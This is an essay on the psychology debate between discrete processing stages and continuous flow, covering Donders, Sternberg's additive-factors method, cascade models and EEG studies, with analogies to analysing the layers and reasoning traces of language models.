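# Processing stages or continuous flow: what a psychology debate teaches about dividing up model reasoning

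## What it means for thinking to proceed in stages or to flow

Cognitive psychologists disagree about how the parts of a mental task fit together. Even a simple task, such as pressing one key for a word and another for a nonsense string, seems to require perceiving the letters, consulting memory, deciding and moving a finger. On one view, these are processing stages, and each finishes before the next begins. On the rival view, they form a continuous flow, in which each operation keeps passing unfinished results to the next, so the finger movement may start being prepared while the letters are still being perceived. The debate took its modern form in the 1960s and 1970s. It now also applies to language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), because researchers who study them also want to divide a long piece of processing into parts and have to decide what would count as a part.

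Psychologists and researchers who study language models both have to infer the operations they want to describe. A psychologist can't watch a decision form in another person's mind, and works instead from the response, any errors, and the time the response takes. *Modern Mental Chronometry*, a review of the field by Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988), notes that conclusions typically rest on just two measurements, reaction time and accuracy. From these, psychologists hope to learn how many processes a task involves, what each one does, how long it takes, and whether it runs at the same time as others. Someone studying a language model can inspect every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labelled to show where one operation ends and another starts.

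### Timing the mind by subtraction

Reaction time is the interval between the onset of a stimulus and the response to it. Few people saw any point in measuring it before the middle of the nineteenth century. According to Meyer and colleagues, many scholars thought that thought was instantaneous, and the physiologist Johannes Müller wrote in 1838 that science would probably never measure the speed of nervous action. Around 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured it at about 50 metres per second in humans, well below the speed of sound, which raised the possibility that thinking took time too.

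According to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*, the Dutch scientist Franciscus Donders, working with a student named De Jaager in the early 1860s, made the first attempt to measure the component processes of a simple task. His 1868 paper *The speed of mental processes* set out the reasoning that psychologists now call the subtraction method. The method compares three tasks, illustrated below with coloured lights.

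| Task | What the person does | What the task adds to seeing and moving |
|---|---|---|
| A | Presses a button whenever the light comes on | Nothing |
| C | Sees a red or a green light and presses only for red | Telling the colours apart |
| B | Sees a red or a green light and presses left for red, right for green | Telling the colours apart and selecting a response |

Suppose the average reaction times are 220 milliseconds for Task A, 260 for Task C and 310 for Task B (the figures are invented). Subtracting Task A from Task C gives 40 milliseconds for discrimination, and subtracting Task C from Task B gives 50 milliseconds for selecting the response. The unknown time that the eye, nerves and muscles need cancels out because it is common to all three tasks.

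The arithmetic assumes that the processes strictly follow one another, so that their durations add up to the reaction time. It also assumes that changing the task inserts or removes a whole stage and leaves every other stage unchanged, which psychologists call pure insertion. If either assumption fails, as Meyer and colleagues put it, the enterprise collapses "like a house of cards". For a while, few people worried about this. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first official laboratory of experimental psychology, added another task in which the person had to identify each stimulus before responding, but always made the same response. He claimed to have isolated more than half a dozen distinct mental processes.

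Wundt's own student Oswald Külpe made the damaging criticism in his 1893 textbook, *Outlines of Psychology*. He argued that subtraction is valid only if the added mental act is the sole difference between the two tasks. Külpe granted that a person's preparation may sometimes be the same in both, as when one task calls for discrimination and the other for choice, but found that it usually differs. Someone who knows exactly which stimulus is coming can prepare for it, while someone who must first identify it can prepare only in a general way. Identification appeared to add 30 to 50 thousandths of a second, but Külpe saw no way to tell how much of this was identification and how much was poorer preparation. There was good reason to suspect preparation, because telling people to attend to the coming movement instead of the coming stimulus changed their reaction time by roughly twice as much,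 without adding a mental act.

Practice made the problem worse. A beginner at Task B may hesitate between the two buttons, but after enough repetition the stimulus triggers the right movement directly. Task B minus Task C therefore measures something different as the experiment goes on. Külpe still thought reaction times could show how conditions such as practice or the kind of stimulus affected a response, but he gave up the claim that they could measure the absolute duration of an act of discrimination or choice.

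This criticism leaves open whether stages exist. Even if the mind worked in perfectly separate stages, the subtraction method would fail if those stages ran faster or slower from one task to the next. Nor is a successful subtraction evidence for stages, since any two reaction times have a difference and researchers using the method have named it in advance. Laboratories obtained inconsistent estimates, and research of this kind declined for half a century. In 1969 Saul Sternberg revived the search for stages with the additive-factors method, which varies the difficulty of one task instead of adding or removing a stage. Subtraction is still used elsewhere, and according to Radboud University it forms the basis of much modern brain imaging. Pure insertion has also remained in dispute. In 1994 Ilan and Miller published a paper on mental rotation titled *A violation of pure insertion*.

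### Overlap in time and the form of the output

Talk of "stages versus flow" mixes two questions, and much confusion in the later literature comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to both. The first is whether a process starts before the process that feeds it has finished. The second is whether the earlier process passes on a definite item, such as "the light is red", or a quantity that can take any value, such as a growing strength of evidence for red.

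Psychologists usually draw perception, decision and action as boxes with arrows between them. *A response‐locking protocol to boost sensitivity for fMRI‐based neurochronometry* (2020), a paper on brain imaging, points out that such diagrams show the order of the processes but mislead about when each one starts and stops. Even if a later process depends entirely on an earlier one, both can be active at the same time.

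In 1993, the US National Institute of Mental Health supported a research plan, preserved in the grants database Grantome, that proposed to test the two questions separately. The plan also stated that both discrete and continuous models were compatible with the evidence then available. If the questions are independent, there are four possible arrangements rather than two.

| | Output is a definite item | Output is a graded quantity |
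|---|---|---|
| **Next process waits** | Perception finishes, then sends "red" | Perception finishes, then sends one estimate of how bright the light is |
| **Next process starts early** | Perception sends "red" while it is still working out the shape | Perception sends rising evidence for red from the beginning |

Both arrangements in the upper row consist of processing stages as defined above, even though one of them passes on a graded quantity. The lower right corner is full continuous flow, and its best-known version is the cascade model that James McClelland published in 1979. People tend to overlook the lower left corner.

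### Three senses of "discrete"

Meyer and colleagues use "discrete" for any set of internal states that one could in principle count, so a discrete process may have many intermediate levels and need not be all-or-none. In *Discrete and continuous models of human information processing* (1988), the psychologist Jeff Miller added that a process can be discrete in its code, transformation or transmission, and that a model which is discrete in one respect may be continuous in another.

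The code is the form in which a process represents information. It can be discrete, like the identity of a letter, which is an S or a T and nothing in between, or continuous, like the apparent brightness of a lamp.

The transformation is the process that turns the input into the output. When people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed, they seem to turn a mental image of it upright. On the usual account, this transformation is continuous because the image passes through the angles in between. A discrete transformation would go from "not yet identified" to "identified" in a single step.

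Transmission is how a process passes its result to the next process. It is discrete if the process passes on the whole result at once, when it is complete, and continuous if the process passes on partial results as they develop. In mental rotation, for example, the image of a letter may turn gradually, yet the process that decides whether the letter is mirror-reversed may receive nothing until the image is upright. Evidence that something changes gradually inside one process is therefore not evidence that the next process receives the intermediate states. The same caution applies to language models, where a researcher may find a quantity that changes smoothly in the middle of the network but has no effect on later computation.

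Miller also treated the difference between discrete and continuous transmission as one of grain size. A process might send information about the whole stimulus in one packet, two, or a hundred. As the packets become smaller and more frequent, discrete transmission becomes harder to distinguish from a continuous stream, until no realistic experiment could tell them apart.

### Overlapping processes that send discrete packets

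Miller had already proposed a model for the lower left corner of the table. His asynchronous discrete-coding model, from 1982, assumes that evaluating a stimulus produces a separate packet for each basic feature, and that each packet leaves as soon as it is ready.

Take a task in which people see an S or a T, either large or small. They respond to S with the left hand and to T with the right, using one finger of each hand for large letters and another for small. Suppose the letter's name is easier to make out than its size. Evaluation might identify the letter as S after 150 milliseconds and send that packet on, so that preparation of the left hand begins. Evaluation of the size continues until 250 milliseconds, when the packet "large" arrives and determines which finger will move. The two processes overlap for 100 milliseconds, but response preparation never receives a half-identified letter.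 Under the cascade model, it would receive activation in favour of S from the start, slight at first and then growing.

Miller's experiments tested whether people prepare part of a response before they have finished evaluating the stimulus. Meyer and colleagues summarise the results as implying that people do so in some circumstances but not in all. These findings count against a strict sequence in which evaluation finishes before any preparation begins, but they don't favour graded flow, because output passed on in packets would produce them too.

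Recordings of brain activity can also reveal early output. The lateralized readiness potential is an electrical signal over the scalp that grows when one hand prepares to move. Xie, Cui and colleagues (2022) used it in *Information transmission in action video gaming experts* as an index of partial information transmission in expert and amateur players. Their participants heard sounds that called for one of two responses or for none. In such a task, if one feature of the sound indicates the hand and a slower feature indicates whether to respond, a signal of hand preparation on trials without a response means that the first feature arrived early. This is more direct evidence of overlap than reaction times, but, like Miller's experiments, it largely leaves open whether the information arrived as a discrete packet or continuously.

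The same events can count as stages or as overlapping processes, depending on how finely the investigator divides them. If "evaluating the stimulus" counts as one process, it overlaps with preparation of the hand in the example with S and T. If "identifying the letter" and "judging the size" count as two processes, identification finishes before preparation begins, so identification and preparation meet the definition of processing stages. Anyone who claims to have found stages, or to have found none, should therefore say how finely they divided the processing.

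### How an average can hide a sudden step

Reaction times and errors vary a great deal from trial to trial, so experimenters average them. Averaging sudden steps that occur at different times on different trials can produce a smooth curve, which makes a sudden process look gradual. Psychologists and model researchers both face this averaging artefact.

Suppose a person does ten trials of a task with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time. On each trial the person knows nothing about the answer until a certain moment, when the probability of a correct answer jumps from 50 to 100 per cent. The jump comes after 100 milliseconds on the first trial, 200 on the second, and so on up to 1,000 on the tenth.

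| Time (ms) | Trials that have jumped | Average probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | 60% |
| 500 | 5 | 75% |
| 800 | 8 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% |

The average rises by five percentage points every 100 milliseconds. With a thousand trials and jumps at irregular moments, it would look like a ramp, although no single trial rises gradually. Ten other trials on which knowledge grows gradually, by five points every 100 milliseconds, would have the same average.

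The two processes differ in their spread around the average. At 500 milliseconds, the sudden process has five trials at 50 per cent and five at 100, while the gradual process has all ten at 75. An experimenter who could see those values could tell the processes apart, but a person gives only one answer per trial, and it is either right or wrong. Psychologists have therefore had to look for the difference indirectly, in the shape of whole distributions of reaction times.

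Aligning the trials on their own jumps before averaging restores the step if the times of the jumps are known independently. If the times have to be estimated from the curves themselves, alignment can mislead, because a gradual but noisy curve always has some place where it happens to rise most steeply. Aligning the trials on those places will create a step in the average that none of the trials contained.

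### Two orders in which to divide a model's work

These questions also apply to language models, which work on tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, often several dozen, each of which revises the numbers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software around the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers have trained recent models to write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which works through the problem before the answer and can be many thousands of tokens long.

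A model's work follows two sequences. The model runs through its layers from first to last to produce each token, and it generates the reasoning trace token by token until it reaches the answer. A claim that a model "reasons in stages" may refer to either sequence, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

The order of a model's layers does not determine whether the operations that interest a researcher overlap. For any one token, each layer begins only when the previous one has finished, and it receives a list of finely graded numbers. Layers are therefore stages with graded outputs, which puts them in the upper right corner of the earlier table. But a layer is a unit of engineering, and not necessarily a unit of thought. For example, recalling a fact might take six layers, and using that fact might begin in the third of them.

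The text of the trace, by contrast, is discrete, because each step adds one token from a fixed vocabulary. But graded information also passes forward, since most designs let the model's layers draw on stored numbers computed from the hidden states of earlier tokens when processing a new one. The model may have a conclusion available in some partial form well before it writes the words. Whether a full stop in the text also marks a boundary in the processing is an empirical question.

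Researchers who work with models have an advantage over Donders and Külpe. They can stop a trace at a chosen token and sample a fresh answer from that point a hundred times, which gives them a probability for a single trace, whereas psychologists get one answer per trial. They can also delete a sentence and compare the outcomes with and without it. But this is subtraction again, and Külpe's objection still applies, because deleting the sentence may change the rest of the processing.

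## The case for stages: the additive-factors method

Saul Sternberg partly avoided Külpe's objection by giving people one task under several conditions, each expected to slow a particular part of it. He then checked whether the delays added up. *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) introduced this additive-factors method as a way to discover stages, whereas subtraction could only time them.

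### What counts as a stage

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines stages as "functionally distinct operations that occur during non-overlapping epochs". The response comes once all the stages are complete. A stage is therefore a period in which a certain operation takes place, and it need not correspond to a particular part of the brain.

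A stage model allows feedback if the boxes in its diagram stand for periods of time. A reader might perceive a letter, take in the letters around it, and then use the same letter-perceiving machinery in a later stage to correct the first impression. According to Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, some critics have missed this because they read the boxes as processors in a pipeline, through which information can only move forwards. A stage also doesn't always need data from the one before it. Someone looking for a target in a display may compare it with one item after another, and each comparison can count as a stage.

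### Why delays in separate stages add

Suppose a task consists of stage A followed by stage B. The reaction time (RT) is then the sum of their durations. Suppose also that factor F changes the duration of A only and factor G changes the duration of B only. If a(F) and b(G) are the average durations of the two stages, then

mean RT = a(F) + b(G).

Moving F from its easy level, F₁, to its hard level, F₂, adds a(F₂) − a(F₁), whatever the level of G. Moving G from G₁ to G₂ adds b(G₂) − b(G₁), whatever the level of F. Making both changes adds the two delays together:

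RT(F₂, G₂) − RT(F₁, G₁) = [a(F₂) − a(F₁)] + [b(G₂) − b(G₁)].

Stage durations vary from trial to trial, but the result holds for averages because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. This is true even if trials with a slow stage A also tend to have a slow stage B, so the derivation doesn't require the two durations to be statistically independent.

Factors that influence the same stage usually interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For example, a stage might make several comparisons, one after another. If blurring the stimulus lengthens each comparison from 40 to 50 milliseconds, it adds 10 milliseconds when there is one comparison and 40 when there are four. But the effects of two factors on the same stage can also be additive, as when each factor contributes its own fixed delay.

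Here is an example with invented times. People see a bright or faint arrow. In some blocks of trials they press the key on the side it points to, and in others they press the opposite key.

| Mean reaction time (ms) | Same side | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright arrow** | 400 | 480 |
| **Faint arrow** | 450 | 530 |

Dimming the arrow costs 50 milliseconds under either rule, and the opposite-side rule costs 80 milliseconds at either brightness. The interaction contrast is the difference between the two costs of dimming:

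(530 − 480) − (450 − 400) = 50 − 50 = 0.

We would expect this pattern if brightness affects a stage that identifies the arrow and the rule affects a later stage that selects the key. If the last cell were 570 instead of 530, dimming would add 90 milliseconds under the opposite-side rule and still add 50 under the other, giving a contrast of 90 − 50 = 40. The factors would then interact, and the simplest explanation within a stage model would be that both affect at least one of the same stages.

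A contrast of zero doesn't show how long either stage lasts. The 400 milliseconds in the first cell could be 150 for identification and 250 for everything else, or 300 and 100.

### The assumptions

The derivation requires each stage to finish before the next begins. If identifying the arrow and selecting the key happened at the same time, and the response had to wait for the slower of the two, some of the delay in one would pass while the other was still running. Slowing both would then tend to add less time than the sum of the delays from slowing each one alone.

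The method also requires selective influence, which means that each factor changes one stage without affecting the other. The factors must change how long the stages take, but not which stages occur. If an arrow were so faint that people gave up trying to see it and guessed, the experiment would be comparing two different tasks, and Külpe's objection would apply in full.

The most easily overlooked requirement is that the quality of a stage's output must not depend on how long the stage took or on the factor that slowed it. If a faint arrow takes longer to identify and also leaves a poorer representation for the next stage, key selection will slow down too, although brightness has no direct effect on it. As Sternberg notes in the 2001 paper, this rule needs careful reading, because a later stage often does operate on what an earlier one supplies. The output must still convey the arrow's identity,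 but anything in it that would change how long the next stage takes must stay constant.

Researchers also need precise data, since the evidence for separate stages is the absence of an interaction. If each of the four averages in the table had a standard error of 5 milliseconds and the errors were independent, the contrast would have a standard error of 10 milliseconds. An observed value of zero would be compatible with a true interaction of nearly 20. Sternberg warns against concluding that an effect is absent just because the data are too noisy to show it. One remedy is an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses a range of interactions small enough to be negligible and then has to show that the true value falls within it.

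Sternberg argued in 2013 that an experimenter need not prove selective influence before looking for additivity. Successive stages and selective influence together form a joint hypothesis that predicts additivity, so finding additivity supports both. It doesn't prove them, because some models without strict stages also predict additive means. Roberts and Sternberg have tested two of these models. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, since either part of the hypothesis may be wrong, or the experimenter may have picked the wrong factors.

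### Searching memory for a digit

The best-known use of this reasoning came from a simple memory task. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students a series of one to six digits. A test digit appeared after a two-second pause and a warning signal. The students pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They made errors on only 1.3 per cent of trials.

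Each extra digit in memory added 37.9 milliseconds to the mean reaction time, and a straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance in the means. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in memory for many trials. Each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds, even after an average of 120 trials with the same set.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 per second. They also seem to go through the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, a list of *s* digits would require (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was present and *s* when it was absent. The line for "yes" responses would then be half as steep as the line for "no". In the second experiment the two slopes differed by only 1.6 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.0.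 The increase in response time with list length was also too large for comparisons that all start together and run independently. But simultaneous comparisons could still produce it if they slowed each other down as their number grew.

Varying set size reveals only the part of the process that depends on set size. The time for everything else, from seeing the digit to moving the hand, is combined in the height at which the line meets the vertical axis. To separate seeing from comparing, Sternberg added a second factor in *Two operations in character recognition* (1967), which was whether the test digit was clear or had a checkerboard pattern over it. Twelve students did the task with sets of one, two and four digits in two sessions about a week apart. The test digit appeared for 44 milliseconds.

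The pattern might slow the initial encoding of the digit, which happens once per trial, and so raise the whole line by a constant amount. Or it might slow each comparison and make the line steeper. Sternberg's fitted lines show the following slowdowns.

| Extra time for a degraded digit (ms) | Set of one | Set of four | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Session 1** | 75 | 98 | 23 |
| **Session 2** | 66 | 74 | 8 |

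Most of the slowdown occurred regardless of the size of the set, so the pattern mainly affected encoding. In the first session, it also added a statistically reliable 7.6 milliseconds to each comparison, an increase of 21 per cent. Sternberg concluded that some of the pattern's visual noise remained after encoding and interfered with the comparisons. If encoding had already turned the digit into its name, no visual noise would have remained. People must therefore have been comparing something closer to a cleaned-up image or a list of visual features.

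Session 1 did not meet the constant-output requirement of the later additive-factors method. By Session 2 the extra time per comparison had fallen to 2.7 milliseconds, and Sternberg treated the two lines as practically parallel. But the standard error was 3.8 milliseconds, so the effect could still have been as large as in Session 1. The experiment is good evidence that degradation mostly affects encoding, and weaker evidence that it doesn't affect comparison at all.

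A third factor in the same data is whether the correct answer was "yes", as it was on about 27 per cent of trials, or "no". The fitted line for "yes" responses met the vertical axis 22 milliseconds higher than the line for "no". It was also slightly but not reliably less steep, and the gap between the lines shrank from about 17 milliseconds for one digit to about 1 for four. Degradation slowed both answers almost equally, by 84.8 and 84.2 milliseconds in the first session and by 68.6 and 70.6 in the second. By additive-factors reasoning, the answer therefore affects a stage other than encoding, perhaps a later one that turns the outcome of the search into a response.

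### The gain over subtraction

Unlike subtraction, the additive-factors method makes a testable prediction, that the interaction contrast will be zero. It also uses the data to determine which factors to group together. Sternberg didn't have to assume that degradation affected only encoding, and the results of the first session showed that it affected more than encoding.

However, the additive-factors method usually doesn't measure how long each stage takes, which is what Donders wanted to know. At most, it gives a lower limit. If degrading a digit adds about 65 milliseconds to encoding, then encoding the degraded digit takes at least that long.

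Külpe's worry about preparation also applies, in a milder form, to the 1967 experiment. Clear and degraded digits came in separate blocks, so the students knew which kind to expect and could prepare differently. Sternberg considered the possibility that people who expect a degraded digit hold several variants of each remembered digit in mind and so have more comparisons to make, but the results could not rule this out. Mixing clear and degraded digits at random within a block would prevent such preparation.

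### Parts that can change separately

The 2001 paper puts stages in a broader framework. Sternberg calls two parts of a process modules if you can change each without changing the other. Stages are one kind of module, and measuring reaction time is one way to find them.

A 1981 rat experiment by Seth Roberts illustrates the idea without relying on additive times. A light or sound came on, and on some trials the first lever press after a fixed interval brought food. On trials without food, the rats pressed faster and faster until about the time food would normally have become available, then slowed down. Roberts measured when the pressing peaked and how fast it was at the peak.

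| Change in the experiment | Effect on time of peak | Effect on rate at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Food available after 40 seconds instead of 20 | 20 ± 1 seconds later | −1.3 ± 2.5 presses per minute |
| Food on 80 per cent of trials instead of 20 | 1.1 ± 1.0 seconds | 42 ± 5 presses per minute more |

Each change had a large effect on one measure and little or none on the other. This suggests that the rat has a clock separate from whatever sets its rate of responding. The inference depends on all four cells. The bottom row shows that the rate of pressing isn't simply hard to change, which could otherwise explain why it barely changed in the top row.

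Such parts are appealing because researchers can use further experiments to work out what each one does. Interrupting the signal early in a trial changed the time of the peak but not the rate, while feeding the rats beforehand did the reverse. If two supposed parts always changed together, researchers would have little reason to name them separately.

Parts of a process that can be changed separately don't have to run one after another, as stages do. Sternberg describes an experiment by Osman and colleagues in which people used a character's position to choose which hand to respond with, and its category, letter or digit, to decide whether to respond at all. Timing was measured from the brain signal that accompanies preparation of a hand. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision to withhold a response by 43 milliseconds but did not delay the start of hand preparation,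 at about 170 milliseconds. Combined with a second experiment that varied the rule for choosing the hand, this result suggested that two modules were running in parallel.

### Looking for the sequence inside single trials

Reaction time provides only one number per trial, so supporters of stages now look for evidence in recordings from scalp electrodes, which are continuous from stimulus to response. These signals are weak and noisy, so researchers have traditionally averaged them over many trials, which blurs any event whose timing varies from trial to trial.

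John Anderson and colleagues offered a way around this in *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (2016), which they presented as an extension of Sternberg's method. They used a hidden semi-Markov model, a statistical model that treats a process as a series of unobserved states, each lasting a variable time. Each change of state leaves a brief pattern across the electrodes. In a study of associative recognition, in which people judge whether items belong together, they used the model to estimate how many stages there were and how long each lasted. They found the typical effect of set size in a late stage of comparison and decision, which fits Sternberg's reading of the memory-search task.

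Weindel, van Maanen and Borst (2024), in *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, generalised the approach. Their method treats each event as a short wave, shaped like half a sine curve, that appears on every trial with the same distribution over the scalp but at different times. The computer slides this wave along the recording from each electrode and scores how well it matches at each moment. For a single event in a trial with reaction time T, the score for time *t* is

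match at *t* × probability that the event takes *t* to occur × probability that the rest takes T − *t*.

When there are several events, the expected time of each one depends on when the previous one occurred. The electrode pattern and typical timing of each event are unknown, so the computer starts with a guess, works out when the events probably occurred on every trial, uses those times to improve the guess, and repeats until the fit hardly changes. To find the number of events, it can look for the earliest one first and then search for another after it. The result is the probability that a given event happened at each moment of each trial.

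The estimated times of events depend heavily on their assumed order. In a simulated trial with a response at 450 milliseconds, the patterns for the first and last events matched the recording at the same moments. The constraints on order and timing put the first event at around 50 milliseconds and the last at around 350.

In *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, Weindel, Borst and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 26 people who judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The difference in contrast was always 5 percentage points, but the average contrast of the two patches varied from very low to very high. People detect stronger stimuli faster (Piéron's law), but a fixed difference becomes harder to notice as the stimuli get stronger (Fechner's law). Higher contrast should therefore shorten perception and lengthen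 the decision.

The analysis found five events. The first three occurred at roughly 40, 110 and 200 milliseconds, and Weindel and colleagues attribute them to early visual processing, visual encoding and the orienting of attention. The fourth came about 100 milliseconds before the response and seems to mark the start of the movement. The fifth came just before the response and seems to mark the end of the decision.

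When the instructions stressed speed, raising contrast from zero to full shortened each of the two intervals between the first three events by about 8 milliseconds. It lengthened the interval from the third event to the fourth by 46 milliseconds, and the one from the fourth to the fifth by 12. Contrast therefore affects both perception and decision, so it is not a selective factor in Sternberg's sense. Reaction time alone would show only the net change. Contrast and the instruction to be accurate both changed the interval between the first two events, but their estimated interaction there was only 0.7 milliseconds (95 per cent credible interval −4 to 5), even though the rule is that factors sharing a stage will usually interact.

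### Does the method find a sequence or impose one?

One objection is that this kind of analysis assumes events occur in a fixed order on every trial, so it will always return a sequence. It would do so even if the underlying processes overlapped, which means the sequence is not evidence that the brain's processes ran one after another.

Weindel and colleagues concede much of this. They write that if two events overlap within a trial, the method will detect only the one with the stronger signal and the closer link to its neighbours. Their recordings contain signs of another visual response close to the second event, which the method could not recover. The method also assigns a time to every event on every trial, even if the event didn't happen. They leave checking for missing events to future work.

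Their evidence for the events comes from varying the contrast of the patches. They fitted one model to all the data without including contrast as an input. The intervals it found still changed in the directions that the two laws predict, and the decision interval also predicted how often people answered correctly. Arbitrary slices of the recording would be unlikely to show these patterns, so the events probably do mark something real about perception and decision. But overlapping processes whose signals peak in a regular order might produce the same results.

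Two of the findings point towards overlap. The movement seems to begin before the decision is over, which Weindel and colleagues take to mean that people continue weighing evidence after they start to act. The signal linked to the decision also rises gradually before its peak, at a rate related to accuracy. A sequence of brief events is therefore compatible with gradual, overlapping activity between them, so five events in order don't amount to five processing stages in the strict sense.

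Evidence that doesn't assume the order of the stages comes from three epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. In *Dynamic Brain Interactions during Picture Naming*, Giahi Saravani, Forseth and colleagues (2019) recorded activity in six brain regions while the patients named line drawings aloud. Their statistical model allowed the activity to switch among several hidden states, each with its own pattern of influence between regions. The model was biased towards staying in the same state from one moment to the next, but otherwise started with no bias about which state followed which.

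Four states fitted best, one of them a resting state before the picture and after the answer. The three active states came in a fairly consistent order. A visual state dominated for about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, a language state followed until the patient began to speak, and an articulation state lasted until the speech ended. In the two patients with electrodes over the language-dominant left hemisphere, the language state lasted longer on trials with slower responses. The length of the visual state was unrelated to response time. Variation in speed thus came largely from one part of the sequence, which fits a stage account.

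Giahi Saravani and colleagues argue that this progression counts against theories in which seeing, finding the word and speaking blend together from the start. The order is a finding, since the model could have returned a different one or none. It is less certain that the states are separate, because the model assigns each moment to a single state and cannot represent a blend. There may also be a lot of overlap within the language state. Psychologists usually divide the work it covers into retrieving the meaning, choosing the word and assembling its sounds, and Giahi Saravani and colleagues suggest that these may interact so closely that the model merges them into one state. The same limits apply when researchers fit such switching models to the hidden states of a language model and call the results regimes.

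## The case for continuous flow: cascades and evidence accumulation

Sternberg's derivation requires each stage to finish before the next begins. Supporters of continuous flow see no good reason for a later process to wait. A nerve cell that receives signals from the eye changes its firing within a fraction of a second, well before the brain has identified what the eye sees. If the cells that prepare a finger movement receive some of that activity, preparation can start at once and adjust as more arrives. Meyer and colleagues judge this arrangement plausible, given how nerve cells connect and behave.

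On this view, all the processes in a task are active almost from the start, and the information available to each one improves over time. People can respond whenever they choose, using the information available so far, but an early response is more likely to be wrong. Meyer and colleagues point out that each condition of an ordinary reaction-time experiment may supply only one point on a curve relating speed to accuracy. Some critics of these experiments therefore wanted to vary speed deliberately, for example with a signal to respond immediately. Continuous flow predicts that accuracy will rise smoothly as the signal comes later, although the averaging artefact could produce the same pattern.

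### The cascade model

McClelland's cascade model turns this view into equations. A task involves a chain of levels, perhaps one for the visual features of letters, one for whole letters and one for responses. Each level has an activation, a number that represents how strongly it currently favours a particular feature, letter or response. The full model has many units at each level, and each unit adds up the weighted activations of the units that feed it. For a chain with one unit per level, the rule is

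daᵢ/dt = kᵢ (wᵢaᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the activation of level *i*, aᵢ₋₁ is the activation of the level before it, and wᵢ is the strength of the connection between them. The product wᵢaᵢ₋₁ is the current input to level *i*. The expression in brackets is the gap between that input and the level's activation, and the rate kᵢ determines how quickly the gap closes. For the first level, the stimulus replaces aᵢ₋₁.

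In the equation, each level can start changing before the previous one has settled. Level 2 starts to change as soon as level 1 rises above zero, and the value it is moving towards keeps changing because level 1 is still changing.

In an example with invented numbers, a stimulus supplies a constant input of 100, and both connections have a strength of 1. In each time step, a level closes half the gap between its activation and its input, using the values at the start of the step. In the first step, level 1 rises from 0 to 50, while level 2 stays at 0 because its input was 0 when the step began. In the second step, level 1 rises to 75, and level 2 moves halfway from 0 to 50, reaching 25. In the third step, level 2 moves halfway from 25 to 75, reaching 50, although level 1 is still short of its final value of 100.

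The last two columns of the table each show level 2 after one change to the example. In one, level 1 closes only a quarter of its gap in each step, and in the other, the stimulus supplies 60 instead of 100.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 with a slower level 1 | Level 2 with a weaker stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 88 | 50 | 28 | 30 |
| 4 | 94 | 69 | 43 | 41 |
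| 5 | 97 | 81 | 56 | 49 |
| 6 | 98 | 89 | 66 | 53 |
| Eventually | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Suppose the person responds when level 2 reaches 50. The response then comes after three steps in the original example, five with a slower level 1 and six with a weaker stimulus. For the first four steps, the effects of the two changes on level 2 are hard to tell apart. But if the person is more cautious and waits for level 2 to reach 65, they respond at step 6 with the slower level 1 and never respond with the weaker stimulus.

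A factor can therefore change the rate at which activation grows, the final level it reaches, or both. Extra time makes up for a slower rate but can't fully make up for a lower final level. An experiment that measures only the average reaction time at one level of caution can't separate these effects. McClelland showed that factors that change the rates of two different processes should have additive effects on reaction time, so cascades can produce the result that Sternberg took as evidence for stages.

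We can also solve the equations exactly. If a stimulus of strength S comes on at time 0, both connections have a strength of 1 and the two rates differ, then

a₂(t) = S [1 − (k₂e^(−k₁t) − k₁e^(−k₂t)) / (k₂ − k₁)].

S sets the final height of the curve, and the two rates set its shape. Swapping k₁ and k₂ leaves the formula unchanged, so we can't tell from the chain's output which level was slower.

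The expression in square brackets also gives the probability that two strict stages, run one after the other, have both finished by time *t*, if their durations are independent and exponentially distributed with rates k₁ and k₂. The formula therefore describes activation that grows gradually on every trial and, equally well, the average of many trials on which a two-stage process finishes abruptly.

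The one abrupt event in McClelland's cascade model is carrying out the response, a discrete act that begins when activation passes a criterion. The model also includes random variation, because without it the same stimulus would always produce the same response after the same delay.

### When the wrong hand starts to respond

The best-known behavioural evidence for continuous flow comes from the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced in 1974. People see a row of letters and respond only to the middle one, for example by moving a lever one way for H or K and the other way for S or C. They know where the middle letter will appear but can't fully ignore the others. They respond more slowly to an H surrounded by Ss than to an H surrounded by Ks. In both cases the flanking letters differ from the H, so the extra delay seems to come largely from the response assigned to the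 flankers.

According to *Selective response activation can begin before stimulus recognition*, by Smid, Mulder and Mulder, continuous flow predicts that any information in the display linked to a response should start to activate that response as soon as it is available to the perceptual system. Flankers that call for the correct response should help, and flankers that call for the other response should compete with the correct one.

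Reaction times alone can't show that the wrong response became active, because unhelpful flankers might instead slow people by making the middle letter harder to identify. Muscle recordings give more direct evidence. In one experiment, people responded with a thumb while electrodes recorded muscle activity in both arms. When the flankers were assigned to the other response, there was often some activity in the wrong arm before the person responded correctly.

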